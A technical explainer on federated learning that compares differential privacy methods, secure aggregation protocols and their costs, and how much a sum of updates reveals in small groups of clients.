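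Liu and colleagues instead train B and A in alternate steps, so that noise never enters both at once. They also smooth the noisy gradient by averaging each entry with its neighbours. This roughly halves the length of the noise vector, but blurs the gradient unless neighbouring entries are similar. With eight clients, four per round, and record-level privacy at ε = 1, their method reached 74.56% accuracy on CIFAR-100, a collection of photographs in 100 categories, compared with 55.98% for ordinary LoRA and 67.88% for the best competing method.

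Much of this gain may come from steadier training rather than better tolerance of noise. Relaxing privacy from ε = 1 to ε = 3 raised accuracy by less than one point for both ordinary LoRA and the new method. Giving clients more similar data raised the new method's accuracy at ε = 3 from 75.29% to 89.62%. On the language tasks, where ordinary LoRA already did well, the gains at ε = 1 were only 2 to 5 points.

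The guarantee is also weaker against the server than against outsiders. By Liu and colleagues' formula, the server's ε is √(N/q) times an outsider's, where q is the share of clients that join each round. When ε is 1 for an outsider, it is 4 for the server in the image tests and 10 in the language tests with 20 clients.

### How many clients to ask, and how often

Each update a client sends uses up some of its privacy budget. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2021) therefore choose the number of rounds, T, and the number of clients per round, m, together in *Optimizing the Numbers of Queries and Replies in Federated Learning*. With N clients in total, each sends mT/N updates on average. Every client adds its own noise to protect its records, and that noise must grow with the number of updates it sends.

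The best cohort size depends on how fast the noise grows with the number of replies each client sends. In Zhou and colleagues' analysis of Laplace noise, which satisfies differential privacy with δ = 0, the standard deviation is proportional to this number, so the variance is proportional to (mT/N)². Averaging over m clients divides the variance by m and leaves mT²/N², so a larger cohort makes the average noisier. With Gaussian noise, the noise variance in each reply grows only in proportion to mT/N, so m cancels out after averaging, as in Xu and colleagues' bound, and the largest cohort is best.

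For ten clients holding handwritten digits, their formula gives these numbers of rounds under Laplace noise:

| Clients per round | Best T at ε = 1 | Best T at ε = 5 | Best T at ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 | 121 | 244 |
| 5 | 5 | 32 | 67 |
| 10 | 2 | 20 | 42 |

At ε = 1, each client replies only two or three times, regardless of cohort size. The experimental results matched the theory on cohort size. Loss was lowest with one client per round under Laplace noise and with all ten clients per round under Gaussian noise. On a harder dataset of handwritten letters and digits at ε = 1, training with Laplace noise for 50 rounds ended with a much higher loss than training for 10 or 11.

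For Gaussian noise, Zhou and colleagues recommend including every client in each round and training as long as possible. This advice assumes strongly convex losses and a shrinking step size. For neural networks, the noise term in Xu and colleagues' bound grows with the number of rounds, T, so a project should still limit T.

The Gaussian experiments may also have used too little noise for their stated ε. Each client sampled 1% of its records per reply and replied 100 times. At ε = 1, the formula gives a noise multiplier of about 0.34 times an unspecified constant. Unless that constant is about 6 or more, the multiplier is below 2, where Sander and colleagues found that this kind of formula starts to understate ε.

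Tuning can leak information too. To estimate the constants in the formula, Zhou and colleagues have each client send the server its lowest local loss and the distance from the starting model to its own best model. Both numbers depend on private data, and the procedure adds no noise to them. A project could instead choose T and m using public data, if that data is similar enough to the clients' data to give useful settings.

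### Choosing clients by their privacy budgets

To keep a few clients with strict privacy budgets from dominating the noise, Xu and colleagues ask clients to report their budgets and dataset sizes before training. The server then sets selection probabilities that balance the noise from these strict clients against the bias from selecting some clients more often than their share of the data justifies.

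In the earlier example, ten of the 100 clients need ten times the usual noise. Selecting each of these strict clients one tenth as often as the others lowers the relative privacy error from 0.109 to 0.012, close to the 0.01 for 100 ordinary clients. But it also reduces the strict clients' combined weight in training from 10% to about 1%.

Xu and colleagues tested their method with 100 clients, ten per round, and record-level privacy with δ = 10⁻⁵. In the tests on handwritten digits, each client's ε was a random number between 0 and 1. When the digits were divided among clients at random, selecting clients by privacy budget reached 68.71% accuracy, compared with 28.02% for selecting them by dataset size. When each client held only a few kinds of digit, the accuracies were 67.63% and 14.92%. In the test on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten categories, 30% of clients had ε near 0.5 and 70%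 had ε near 10. Selection by budget reached 32.35% accuracy, and the alternatives were below 23%.

The digit test favours this method because the clients' privacy budgets vary so much. Xu and colleagues' noise formula gives a client with ε = 0.01 over a thousand times the noise variance of one with ε = 1. If all clients have the same budget and equally large datasets, the method selects them equally and gives no benefit. Even with the method's improvement, accuracy on digits is far below the 97% that Geyer and colleagues reached without noise.

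Selecting clients by privacy budget also disadvantages those who want more privacy. If people with a rare disease choose stricter budgets, the model learns least from the patients whose data is hardest to replace. Xu and colleagues prove that their method gives every client some chance of selection, but that chance may be small. Reporting a budget can also reveal sensitive information. In their example, a patient chooses a strict budget because of a sensitive medical condition, and the server would see that choice.

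The same calculation can treat public data as a client with an unlimited privacy budget. The server can select this client often without adding noise, but doing so biases the model if the public data differs from the private data.

### Sharing only part of the model

When clients' data differ, a single shared model may suit none of them well. In *Share Your Representation Only*, Shen, Hassani and colleagues (2023) divide a neural network into two parts. The lower layers turn an image into a short list of features, and the last layer assigns the image to a category. Clients jointly train the lower layers, with clipping and central noise, but each keeps its own last layer private. In each round, a client fits its last layer to its own data, then computes and sends an update for the shared layers.

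Each client's last layer needs no noise because it stays on the client. Sharing only the other layers can also reduce clipping bias, because clients who agree on useful features send shorter and more similar updates. The privacy guarantee assumes a trusted server, or cryptography in its place, and doesn't cover a client's last layer if the client publishes it.

Shen and colleagues compared three approaches under user-level privacy at ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵. In the ordinary approach, clients trained one shared model with noise and then adjusted its last layer on their own data without noise.

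| Dataset | Clients | Categories per client | Each client alone, no noise | Ordinary private training | Shared lower layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 500 | 5 | 50.03% | 46.17% | 53.23% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 2 | 74.06% | 57.02% | 76.23% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 5 | 44.60% | 37.15% | 49.92% |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,000 | 5 | 39.20% | 22.17% | 44.54% |
| Handwriting | 1,000 | 5 | 93.47% | 91.32% | 94.17% |
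| Handwriting | 2,000 | 5 | 90.67% | 86.85% | 92.79% |

Ordinary private training did worse than training alone in every case, while sharing only the lower layers beat training alone by 0.7 to 5.3 points. A project with few users should also compare its method with training alone, since beating another private method means little if each client can do better by itself.

In a handwriting task in *Personalization Improves Privacy-Accuracy Tradeoffs in Federated Learning* (2022), models did better when clients learned less from one another under strong privacy and more under weak privacy. With no sharing at all, the models did very poorly because their lower layers kept their random starting values. Public pretraining could supply useful lower layers without using any of the privacy budget. *SDFLoRA* (2026) starts from a pretrained model, and each client trains one LoRA module that it shares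 with noise and another that it keeps private without noise.

The gains from Shen and colleagues' method have been shown only for groups of 500 to 2,000 clients, and their theory suggests that small groups would benefit much less. For a simplified linear model, the guaranteed error is proportional to p/(Nε), where p is the number of input features. With p = 100 and ε = 1, that ratio is 0.2 for 500 clients but 5 for 20. The error measure can't exceed 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing for 20 clients unless the constants are small. The theorem also assumes at least as many clients as records per client, so it doesn't cover a few hospitals with thousands of patients each. *Private Model Personalization Revisited* (Snedeker, Zhou and Bassily, 2025) proves a smaller privacy error than earlier work for this kind of model and allows for errors in the training labels.

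## How does secure aggregation work, and what does it cost as users are added?

The masks in secure aggregation cancel in the sum, so unlike privacy noise, they don't slow training when few users take part. The extra communication and computation are tiny for five hospitals but grow quickly with the number of clients. In the standard protocol, every client in a cohort exchanges keys with every other client, so total key traffic grows with the square of the cohort size. Newer protocols avoid most of this growth, usually by weakening the guarantees or giving a few clients or servers more work.

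### Keys, masks and shares

In the earlier example, A, B and C hid the values 5, 8 and 3 with masks of 37, 62 and 81. A real protocol also has to set up these masks without revealing them to the server, and to repair the sum when a client disappears. Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2017), in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning*, designed one for phones, which often lose their connection and usually can't contact one another directly. All messages therefore pass through the server. With a cohort of m clients, the protocol has four steps:

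1. Each client creates two pairs of keys, one for masks and one for encrypting messages. It keeps the private keys and sends the public keys to the server, which forwards them to the other clients.
2. Each client picks a random seed for a mask of its own. It splits this seed and its private masking key into m shares each. Every other client gets one share of both, encrypted so that the server can't read them.
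3. Each client adds its own mask to its update, adds or subtracts the masks it has in common with the other clients, and sends the result to the server.
4. The server tells the remaining clients whose masked updates have arrived. They send back the shares it needs to remove the leftover masks.

Two clients create a common mask through Diffie–Hellman key agreement. Client A has a private number a and publishes gᵃ as its public key, where g is a publicly known number. Client B does the same with its private number b and publishes gᵇ. Each raises the other's public key to the power of its own private number, so both get gᵃᵇ. The arithmetic wraps around in a way that makes it infeasible to work out a from gᵃ, so the server can't compute gᵃᵇ from the two public keys. A pseudorandom generator then expands this shared secret into a mask of d random-looking numbers, one for each parameter.

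The clients therefore exchange only short keys instead of a full-length mask for every pair. But the protection then depends on the strength of the cryptography, which it wouldn't with truly random masks.

For step 2, the clients use Shamir's secret sharing, in which any t shares recover a secret but t − 1 shares reveal nothing about it. With t = 2, the shares are points on a random straight line whose height at x = 0 is the secret. If the secret is 7 and the line is 7 + 4x, the shares at x = 1, 2 and 3 are 11, 15 and 19. Any two of these points determine the line and therefore the secret, but a single point fits every possible secret. Larger thresholds use higher-degree curves.

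### Why each client needs a second mask

Suppose B drops out after step 2. Leaving the clients' own masks aside for now, the server receives 4 from A and 60 from C. These sum to 64 instead of 8, the sum of A's 5 and C's 3, because they still include the masks that A and C have in common with B. A added 37 and C subtracted 81. A and C send the server their shares of B's private masking key, which the server uses to rebuild both masks. It then computes 64 − 37 + 81 = 108, which wraps to 8.

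A and C could also send their common secrets with B directly to the server. But in a larger cohort, more clients may drop out while replying, and each dropout would require another repair. With secret sharing, replies from any t clients are enough.

This repair can expose B's private value if B was only slow. B's masked value of 52 may arrive after the server has rebuilt B's masks, and the server can then compute the private value as 52 + 37 − 81 = 8. A dishonest server could do this on purpose by falsely reporting B as missing.

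B's own mask prevents this. If that mask is 25, B sends 77 instead of 52, and the same calculation gives 33, which still includes the mask. For each client, the others release shares of its masking key if its update is missing, or shares of the seed of its own mask if the update has arrived, but never both. The server can therefore remove every mask from the sum, while any single update keeps at least one mask.

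A server that breaks the protocol could still give clients conflicting information about who has dropped out. To prevent this, the clients sign the list of updates that have arrived, and release their shares only when t clients have signed the same list. An honest client signs only one list, so two conflicting lists can't both get t signatures if 2t > m. If c clients collude with the server and sign both lists, t has to satisfy 2t > m + c.

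Bonawitz and colleagues therefore set t just above half of the cohort if the server acts alone, and just above two thirds if almost a third of the clients may collude with it. Clients also need a trusted way to check one another's keys, because otherwise the server could invent all of a client's partners and would know every mask.

### Rounding instead of privacy noise

Masking works on whole numbers in a fixed range. *Information-Theoretic Secure Aggregation With Heterogeneous Client Quantization* (Meel, Ulukus and Tamo, 2026) describes a common way to convert updates into this form. Each client shifts and scales its values to fit the range, then randomly rounds them up or down. For example, 0.3 becomes 1 with 30% probability and 0 otherwise, so the rounding is correct on average.

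The range must also be large enough to hold the sum. If every client sends 16-bit numbers, a sum over 1,000 clients needs 26 bits and a sum over 10,000 clients needs 30. If the range is too small, the sum wraps around and becomes useless, just as a true total of 116 would appear as 16 in the example.

Rounding has far less effect than privacy noise. Suppose a model has a million parameters, each client's update has a length of at most 1, and each value between −1 and 1 is stored in 16 bits. One client's rounding errors form a vector with a typical length of at most 0.015, and averaging over 100 clients reduces this to 0.0015. Central privacy noise at z = 1 has a length of 10 for the same cohort.

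Clients also have to cut off values outside the range, which can bias the average just as clipping for differential privacy can. With secure aggregation, though, a wider range doesn't require more noise, and doubling it at the same precision adds only one bit per number. The server can't check that clients have clipped their updates, because it can't read individual updates. Bonawitz and colleagues considered cryptographic proofs that the values lie in the right range, but in 2017 even one such proof would have required more resources than the whole protocol.

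Secure aggregation doesn't change how the number of users affects convergence, apart from the effects of rounding and clipping. Mehmood, Tatsis and colleagues (2026), in *DISAGG*, trained five models with and without secure aggregation and got the same accuracy after 30 rounds. They used the same rounding in both cases, so the test shows that the cryptography recovers the exact sum but doesn't measure the effect of rounding.

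### What the standard protocol costs

In the protocol of Bonawitz and colleagues, each client sends and receives

2m · 256 + (5m − 4) · 256 bits

of keys and shares, if every key and share takes 256 bits. The first term covers the public keys and the second covers the shares. About three sevenths of this traffic is upload. The client also uploads its masked update, which has d numbers of 16 bits plus the extra bits for the sum. The table shows the costs for a million parameters, for which an unmasked update takes 2 MB.

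| Cohort m | Keys and shares per client | Masked update per client | Keys and shares for the whole cohort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 kB | 2.4 MB | 5 kB |
| 10 | 2.1 kB | 2.5 MB | 21 kB |
| 1,000 | 224 kB | 3.3 MB | 224 MB |
| 10,000 | 2.2 MB | 3.8 MB | 22 GB |

With ten times as many clients, each client handles ten times as many keys and shares, and the total across the cohort grows a hundredfold. The relative overhead is smaller for larger models because the number of keys and shares doesn't depend on model size. For 16,384 clients, Bonawitz and colleagues calculate that secure aggregation requires 3.62 times the traffic of an unmasked upload with about a million parameters, but only 1.98 times with 17 million.

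Secure aggregation adds negligible traffic when there are only a few clients. *Efficient Sparse Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (Beguier, Andreux and Tramel, 2020) compared methods for five clients training a small image classifier. Reaching 98% accuracy took 35.31 MB of traffic without protection and 35.37 MB with the protocol of Bonawitz and colleagues. Both figures use 32 bits per number, so the comparison leaves out any extra bits needed for the sum.

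Computing time depends mostly on how many clients drop out. Bonawitz and colleagues measured it on a single processor thread for updates with 100,000 numbers. They tested the worst case, in which clients drop out after setting up their masks but before sending their updates.

| Cohort | Each client | Server, no dropouts | Server, 10% drop out | Server, 30% drop out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.8 s | 2.0 s | 62 s | 143 s |
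| 1,000 | 1.7 s | 4.9 s | 181 s | 414 s |

If none of 1,000 clients drop out, the server rebuilds only their own masks, one per client. If 100 drop out, it also has to rebuild the 90,000 masks they shared with the other 900. With 300 dropouts, the number of shared masks rises to 210,000. The server took about 2 milliseconds per mask in both cases.

These times don't include waiting for messages. In a separate test between distant data centres, with almost no dropouts, a round of the protocol took the server 15 seconds with 500 clients and 28 seconds with 1,000.

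### Fewer partners for each client

In SecAgg+, the protocol from *Secure Single-Server Vector Aggregation with (Poly)Logarithmic Overhead*, each client has masks in common with a small random group of partners rather than with every other client. The client exchanges keys and shares only with these partners, and their number grows roughly with the logarithm of the cohort size. Beguier and colleagues give an example in which each of 100 million clients needs only 150 partners. By the formula above, keys and shares would then take about 34 kB per client.

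The connections have to join all the clients into a single network. If the clients were split into two separate groups, the masks would cancel within each group and the server could learn two smaller sums. If all of a client's partners colluded with the server, they could remove every mask they shared with that client. Random connections make both outcomes very unlikely in a large cohort. Beguier and colleagues point out that with fewer than ten clients, every client still has to exchange keys with every other client, so the method saves nothing.

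SecAgg+ has lower overhead but weaker guarantees. According to *FASTSECAGG* (Kadhe, Rajaraman and colleagues, 2020), the protocol of Bonawitz and colleagues tolerates any set of dropouts up to its limit and protects against an attacker who chooses which clients to corrupt while the protocol is running. SecAgg+ assumes that clients drop out at random and that the attacker chooses its clients before the protocol starts.

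Kadhe and colleagues' own protocol also assumes random dropouts, but lets the attacker choose which clients to corrupt while the protocol is running. Clients split their updates into shares instead of masking them, which reduces the server's computation from order d·m² to order d·log m. Traffic through the server still has a term that grows with m². In a typical configuration, the protocol tolerates about 10% of clients dropping out and 10% colluding with the server.

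Institutions with reliable connections can use an even simpler design. In *ACCESS-FL* (Nazemi, Mandalari and colleagues, 2024), each client shares masks with only two others, whatever the size of the cohort. A secret seed determines the pairs, so the server doesn't know which clients share masks. Clients don't need individual masks or secret sharing, and they create their keys only once per training run. But if both of a client's partners give the server the masks they share with it, the server can unmask that client's update. The design also assumes that the server follows the protocol and that clients rarely drop out.

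### One message from each client

The protocol of Bonawitz and colleagues needs several exchanges between the server and the clients, and the server has to wait for slow phones in each one. Newer designs need only one message per client in each training round, apart from setting up keys. A small committee, often chosen from the clients, carries out the remaining steps.

In *OPA* (Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou, 2024), each client generates a mask from a short private key. Apart from small rounding errors, the sum of the masks equals the mask generated from the sum of the keys. Each client sends its masked update to the server and shares of its key to the committee. Each committee member adds up the shares it receives and sends the total to the server. The server uses these totals to recover the sum of the keys, generates the corresponding mask and subtracts it from the sum of the masked updates.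 Nothing needs repairing when a client drops out, because its mask doesn't depend on anyone else's.

Willow, a protocol from 2025, also needs only one message from each client and lets clients join or leave freely. According to Mehmood and colleagues, it uses a fixed committee that sets up keys in two exchanges and helps decrypt the sum in two more. Other participants must check that the server combined the updates correctly. In *WillowFold*, Hafezi, Abbaszadeh and colleagues (2026) propose a version that gives these checkers less work.

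DisAgg, the protocol of Mehmood and colleagues, uses some clients as aggregators. Each of the other clients splits its update into encrypted shares, one for each aggregator. The aggregators add up the shares they receive, and the server reconstructs the summed update from their totals. Each share holds several numbers, so each aggregator downloads only a fraction of the data that the clients would otherwise send.

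Mehmood and colleagues compared DisAgg with OPA for 100,000 clients and 100,000 parameters. They measured computing times on server processors and calculated transmission times from typical 5G speeds. Client and committee times are averages per member.

| Part of one round | OPA | DisAgg |
|---|---|---|
| Setup | 51.0 s | 14.0 s |
| Ordinary client | 34.8 s | 19.9 s |
| Committee member or aggregator | 1.3 s | 22.6 s |
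| Server | 211.2 s | 8.9 s |
| Total | 298.3 s | 65.3 s |

DisAgg is faster than OPA mainly because its server does much less work, though its aggregators do much more. With a million clients and a million parameters, the fastest configuration would require each aggregator to download over 12 GB per round, compared with about 32 MB for a committee member in OPA. Using more aggregators would reduce this to about 269 MB each, still a large download for a phone, and Mehmood and colleagues estimate that DisAgg would remain three times as fast as OPA. Neither design offers much to a group of ten clients, because the committee would include most of them.

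Dropouts can also affect the model. In a test with 100 clients, where 10% had slow 3G connections, DisAgg took longer than OPA when the server waited for all of them. Treating the slow clients as dropouts made DisAgg faster but reduced accuracy by about 1.5% after 30 rounds. This loss comes from training on data from fewer clients, not from the cryptography.

### Two or more servers

With several independent servers, clients don't need to exchange keys with one another. In Beguier and colleagues' protocol, each client splits its update into random parts that add up to the update and sends one part to each server. With two servers and arithmetic that wraps around at 100, A could split its value of 5 into 37 and 68, B its 8 into 90 and 18, and C its 3 into 21 and 82. The first server's parts sum to 148, which wraps to 48, and the second server's sum to 168, which wraps to 68. Adding 48 and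 68 gives 116, which wraps to 16, the sum of the three clients' values.

Each server receives only random numbers. The servers send their totals to the clients, so only the clients obtain the combined result. As long as at least one server doesn't collude with the others, an individual update stays hidden even if many clients collude, except for what the sum reveals about it.

The work per client doesn't depend on the cohort size. Each client sends and receives one full-length vector per server, so two servers double the traffic of ordinary training. The computation is simple addition, but a project has to find server operators who won't collude.

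Compression can more than offset the extra traffic. Beguier and colleagues had each client keep only the largest 10% of the numbers in its update and send their signs and a common scale. With five clients and two servers, training reached 98% accuracy with 6.25 MB of traffic, compared with 35.31 MB for ordinary training without protection. The same compression without cryptography needed only 2.05 MB, so protecting the compressed updates roughly tripled the traffic.

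### Adding encrypted updates

Additively homomorphic encryption lets a server add numbers without decrypting them. In the Paillier scheme, for example, multiplying the encrypted forms of 5 and 8 gives an encrypted form of 13. Clients encrypt their updates, the server combines them, and someone with the private key decrypts only the sum. If a client drops out, the server adds fewer updates. The traffic per client doesn't grow with the number of clients, m, so the total traffic is proportional to m instead of m².

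The main risk is exposure of the private key. When each client decrypts the sum for itself, all clients hold the same key, so a single client that shares it with the server exposes everyone's updates. Some schemes split the key so that several parties must cooperate to decrypt anything, which requires more communication.

Encrypted numbers also take up more space and take longer to process. In Beguier and colleagues' comparison with five clients, a scheme based on Paillier encryption needed 80 MB of traffic, more than twice as much as unprotected training. Ahmed, Alsharkawy and colleagues (2026) reduce this overhead by having clients encrypt compact low-rank updates instead of full ones (*Efficient Federated Learning with Low-Rank Updates under Homomorphic Encryption*).

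Many recent medical projects use CKKS, an encryption scheme for approximate calculations with real numbers. In *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning via Differential Privacy and Homomorphic Encryption*, Sharma, Pajula and colleagues (2026) tested it by training models to predict heart disease on records of 660,427 people in Sweden, divided among four clients representing counties. Training with CKKS was about as accurate as training on the combined data, while noise added by each client reduced accuracy, especially for logistic regression. Encryption took more computation than adding noise.

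These models were tiny, with 11 parameters for logistic regression and 66 for the neural network. With the CKKS settings that Sharma and colleagues used, one encrypted block holds up to 4,096 numbers and takes about 200 kB. A full block is therefore about 12 times as large as the same numbers in ordinary 32-bit form, and a block with only 66 numbers leaves most of its space unused.

The overhead also depends on how the data is divided. Yüksel's doctoral research, *Towards End-to-End Privacy-Preserving AI for Real-Time ECG Monitoring* (2026), simulated several hospitals using 21,799 heart recordings from 18,869 patients. *Privacy-preserving AI can protect your heart data, the bill is the problem* (Zorz, October 2026) reported overheads of up to 1,200% from this research.

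| How the data is divided | Extra computation from CKKS | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals have different patients but the same kinds of data | 30% | 97.8% |
| Hospitals have different kinds of data on the same patients | 456% | 99.9% |
| Hospitals have different patients, and another client has heart data on all of them | 58% | 98.2% |
| Mixed division, in which one client also combines the updates and holds the diagnoses | 1,200% | 97.1% |

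Ordinary federated averaging corresponds to the first row, where the overhead is 30%. An earlier journal article on the same system, *Federated learning with homomorphic encryption for secure real time ECG anomaly detection* (2026), gives a range of 30% to 456% in its abstract. The 1,200% overhead applies to a much more complicated arrangement, in which hospitals must combine different information about the same patients during training. Yüksel compared ways of dividing the data and didn't test how the overhead changes as more hospitals join.

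### From five clients to 10,000

The protocol of Bonawitz and colleagues uses more resources with larger cohorts, but dropouts are less likely to make a round fail. The table shows how often too few clients remain to finish a round if each client independently has a 10% chance of dropping out and the threshold t is just above two thirds of the cohort. It also shows how many common masks the server has to rebuild if 10% of clients drop out (one client in the smallest cohort), and how long this takes at 2 milliseconds per mask of 100,000 numbers.

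| Cohort | Dropouts allowed | Chance that the round fails | Common masks to rebuild | Server time on one thread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 8% | 4 | Under 0.1 s |
| 10 | 3 | 1.3% | 9 | Under 0.1 s |
| 1,000 | 333 | Practically zero | 90,000 | 3 minutes |
| 10,000 | 3,333 | Practically zero | 9,000,000 | 5 hours |

A server with many processors could shorten the five hours considerably. Giving each client only 150 partners would reduce the nine million masks to about 135,000, which a single thread could rebuild in under five minutes.

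Computing time is not a problem for five hospitals, which can repeat a failed exchange with very little extra. Their connections are also likely to be more reliable than those of phones, so the 8% is probably too high for them. But each dropout matters more in a small group. If one of five hospitals with equal amounts of data drops out, the round loses a fifth of its data, and each remaining update is hidden in a sum of only four.

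## How much does secure aggregation hide when the group is small?

Secure aggregation hides each client's update among the other updates in the sum, so it hides less when there are fewer clients. With two clients, it hides neither client's update from the other. In larger groups, the sum contains less information about each client, but researchers have still recovered exact sentences from a sum over 64 clients. In practice, the sum alone doesn't satisfy differential privacy. A server that breaks the protocol can also learn about individual clients' data however large the group is.

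### Subtracting known updates

Suppose A and B are the only clients, with private values of 5 and 8. Both learn the sum, 13, from the new model. A subtracts its own 5 and gets B's 8. Cryptography can't prevent this, because A uses only the correct result and its own input.

If c of m clients collude, they can subtract their own updates from the total and get the exact sum of the other m − c. If 15 of 20 hospitals collude, the other five are only as protected as they would be in a group of five. If 19 collude, they learn the last hospital's update exactly. The threshold t in the protocol of Bonawitz and colleagues keeps colluding clients from removing other clients' masks, but it doesn't stop this subtraction.

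A curious client can learn slightly more than a curious server with no accomplices. The server sees the sum of all m updates, but the client can subtract its own update to get the sum of the other m − 1.

### Comparing rounds with different clients

The server can also compare sums from different rounds. If A, B and C hold 5, 8 and 3, the first sum is 16. If C is absent from the next round and A and B send the same values again, the sum is 13, and the difference reveals C's 3. *Securing Secure Aggregation* (Güler et al., 2021) points out that secure aggregation protects each round separately and doesn't prevent such comparisons.

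The comparison is exact only if the remaining clients' updates stay the same between rounds. Suppose every update has length 1 and changes by 0.1 in a random direction each round. The server's estimate of the missing update is then off by about 0.14 if two clients remain, and by about 3.2, more than three times the update's length, if 1,000 remain. Small groups are therefore more exposed to this attack, especially late in training, when updates change little.

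So and colleagues prove that if the server chooses cohorts at random and clients' updates don't change between rounds, the server can almost certainly work out every client's update after N rounds, where N is the number of clients in the population. This holds for large populations if the cohort and the remaining clients each make up a fixed share of the population. A smaller population needs fewer rounds.

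As a remedy, So and colleagues put clients into fixed batches that always join together, so the server can never isolate anything smaller than the sum of a whole batch. Larger batches protect better but leave fewer clients available, because a batch cannot take part if one of its members is missing. In tests on images, the method was almost as accurate as selecting clients at random.

Lam, Wei and colleagues (2021) show in *Gradient Disaggregation* that the server can recover individual clients' updates from the sums without a record of who joined each round. It can infer who joined from the sums and from device logs that count how often each client trained. They separated the updates of up to thousands of simulated clients, but their attack assumes that the server can keep the model unchanged for many rounds, so that each client's updates stay similar. In the protocol of Bonawitz and colleagues,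 the server already knows who took part, which makes separating the updates much easier.

If all 20 hospitals in a project join every round, the server has no different cohorts to compare. A single dropout gives it one.

### How much information a sum contains

Elkordy, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Privacy Does Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation Guarantee?*, measure leakage by mutual information. This is the average number of bits by which seeing the sum reduces an observer's uncertainty about one client's update. If each client sends one gradient computed from B records, a round reveals at most

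K · r / ((m − 1) · B) + (r/2) · log₂(m / (m − 1))

bits about one client. Here r is the number of independent directions in which the gradients vary, and K is a constant that depends on their distribution. Doubling a large group roughly halves both terms. Clients who collude with the server or drop out don't count towards m.

The bound grows in proportion to the number of rounds a client joins. With random cohorts, a client joins about mT/N of the T rounds, so the second term adds up to roughly 0.72 · rT/N bits. The cohort size m cancels out, as it did for privacy noise in large cohorts, so the bound over a whole training run depends on the population size N.

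The proof assumes that all clients' data come from the same distribution and that the gradients' randomness has a fairly regular form. Elkordy and colleagues acknowledge that the usual justification for the second assumption doesn't cover many modern neural networks, so they also estimated the leakage in experiments with 2 to 50 clients. With 32 images per update and more than 20 clients, one round revealed less than 2% of the information in a client's batch of handwritten digits and less than 5% of the information in a batch of CIFAR-10 photographs.

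Five percent of the information in a batch can be more than one image contains. Elkordy and colleagues estimate that a CIFAR-10 image contains 1,403 bits, so a batch of 32 contains about 44,900 bits, and 5% of that is about 2,240. The measurement doesn't show whether the leaked information is spread over the batch or concentrated in one image.

Leakage may also fall more slowly than the theory suggests. In a test with a simple linear model and almost no privacy noise, it fell from 0.234% with two clients to 0.046% with 1,000, a factor of five, while the bound falls by a factor of about 700 or more over the same range. But the neural network that estimates the leakage may not be precise enough to measure such small amounts.

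### Membership inference

In a membership inference attack, the attacker tries to find out whether a particular record or person was in the training data. The answer is a single bit, so even a small leak can be enough to reveal it.

Suppose an attacker knows that a client sent one of two possible updates, for example one computed with a certain record and one without it. The attacker checks which of the two fits the sum better. If the other clients' updates are independent, have a typical length of 1 and vary equally in r directions, the best test succeeds with probability

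Φ( (D/2) · √(r / (m − 1)) ),

where D is the distance between the two possible updates and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The table shows the results for r = 1,000 and D = 1, together with the second term of Elkordy and colleagues' bound.

| Clients in the sum | Information about one client's update | Chance of picking the right update |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 500 bits | Over 99.99% |
| 5 | 161 bits | Over 99.99% |
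| 10 | 76 bits | Over 99.99% |
| 100 | 7 bits | 94% |
| 1,000 | 0.7 bits | 69% |
| 10,000 | 0.07 bits | 56% |

If the updates vary in a million directions instead of 1,000, it takes about a million clients to bring the attacker's success rate down to 69%, compared with 50% for random guessing. This is because the other updates spread over so many directions that they barely obscure the one in which the two candidates differ.

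This is a worst case because it assumes the attacker knows both possible updates exactly. A single record also usually changes an update by much less than the update's full length. With ten clients and D = 0.1, the attacker picks correctly 70% of the time. But if the attacker can repeat the test in 100 rounds and the other updates vary independently, the success rate is again over 99.99%.

Secure aggregation stops many known attacks. *Client-specific Property Inference against Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning* (2023) describes earlier membership attacks that fail when the server sees only sums, because they need individual updates. Its own method works with sums by separating selected features of each client's update. This gave more accurate membership inference than trying to separate the whole update.

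The number of clients also affects whether an attacker can tell which client a training record came from. *Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery* (2022) describes a project among pharmaceutical companies. A company could find out that one of its partners had used a particular training sample, but it could not tell which partner as long as all of them joined every round. With only two companies, it could tell, because it would have only one partner. The project relied on legal controls as well as secure aggregation.

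Attackers can also test the finished model, which secure aggregation doesn't protect. *Privacy-preserving federated tensor decomposition of single-cell immune data* (2026) explains that a result computed from donors' data tends to fit those donors better than other people, and that an attacker who has a donor's data can test for this closer fit.

### When other clients' updates could replace noise

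The unpredictability of the other updates in the sum cannot always replace deliberate privacy noise. Elkordy and colleagues show this with an example of four clients. The last quarter of the entries is zero in three clients' updates but not in the fourth's. The sum then reveals those entries of the fourth update exactly, so no finite ε can hold.

They consider such patterns very unlikely in practice. But these patterns can easily occur in keyboard models, because some parameters may change only for the one client who typed a rare word.

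Zhang, Ezzeldin and colleagues (2024), in *Differentially Private Federated Learning without Noise Addition*, study when a sum of updates can protect single records without added noise. They identify two necessary conditions:

- The randomness in the other clients' updates must be independent of the client's own update.
- If a client replaces a record, the new record's gradient must lie in the space spanned by all the gradients already in the sum.

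These conditions are necessary but not sufficient. Clients normally compute their updates from random batches drawn from a limited number of records, so the sum can take only a limited number of values. Adding a record can make a new value possible, which rules out a meaningful privacy guarantee.

Zhang and colleagues prove a guarantee for a different procedure, in which each client weights all its records with random numbers from a normal distribution. The resulting randomness also has to reach every direction in the space of parameters. Suppose there are m clients with n records each, and each record's gradient has a length of at most S. Then one round satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy with

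ε = [2αBS²/n² + αS²/((α − 1)n)] / (Λ − αS²/n) + ln(1/δ)/(α − 1).

Here B controls how random the weights are, and α is any number above 1 for which Λ − αS²/n is positive. Λ is the sum, over all clients, of the smallest eigenvalue of each client's gradient covariance matrix. This eigenvalue measures how much a client's gradients vary in the direction where they vary least. Adding clients raises Λ and so lowers ε.

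Clipping limits Λ to at most mS²/d, because each client's total variance is at most S² and has to cover all d parameters. The guarantee therefore requires mn > αd, so the clients together need more records than the model has parameters.

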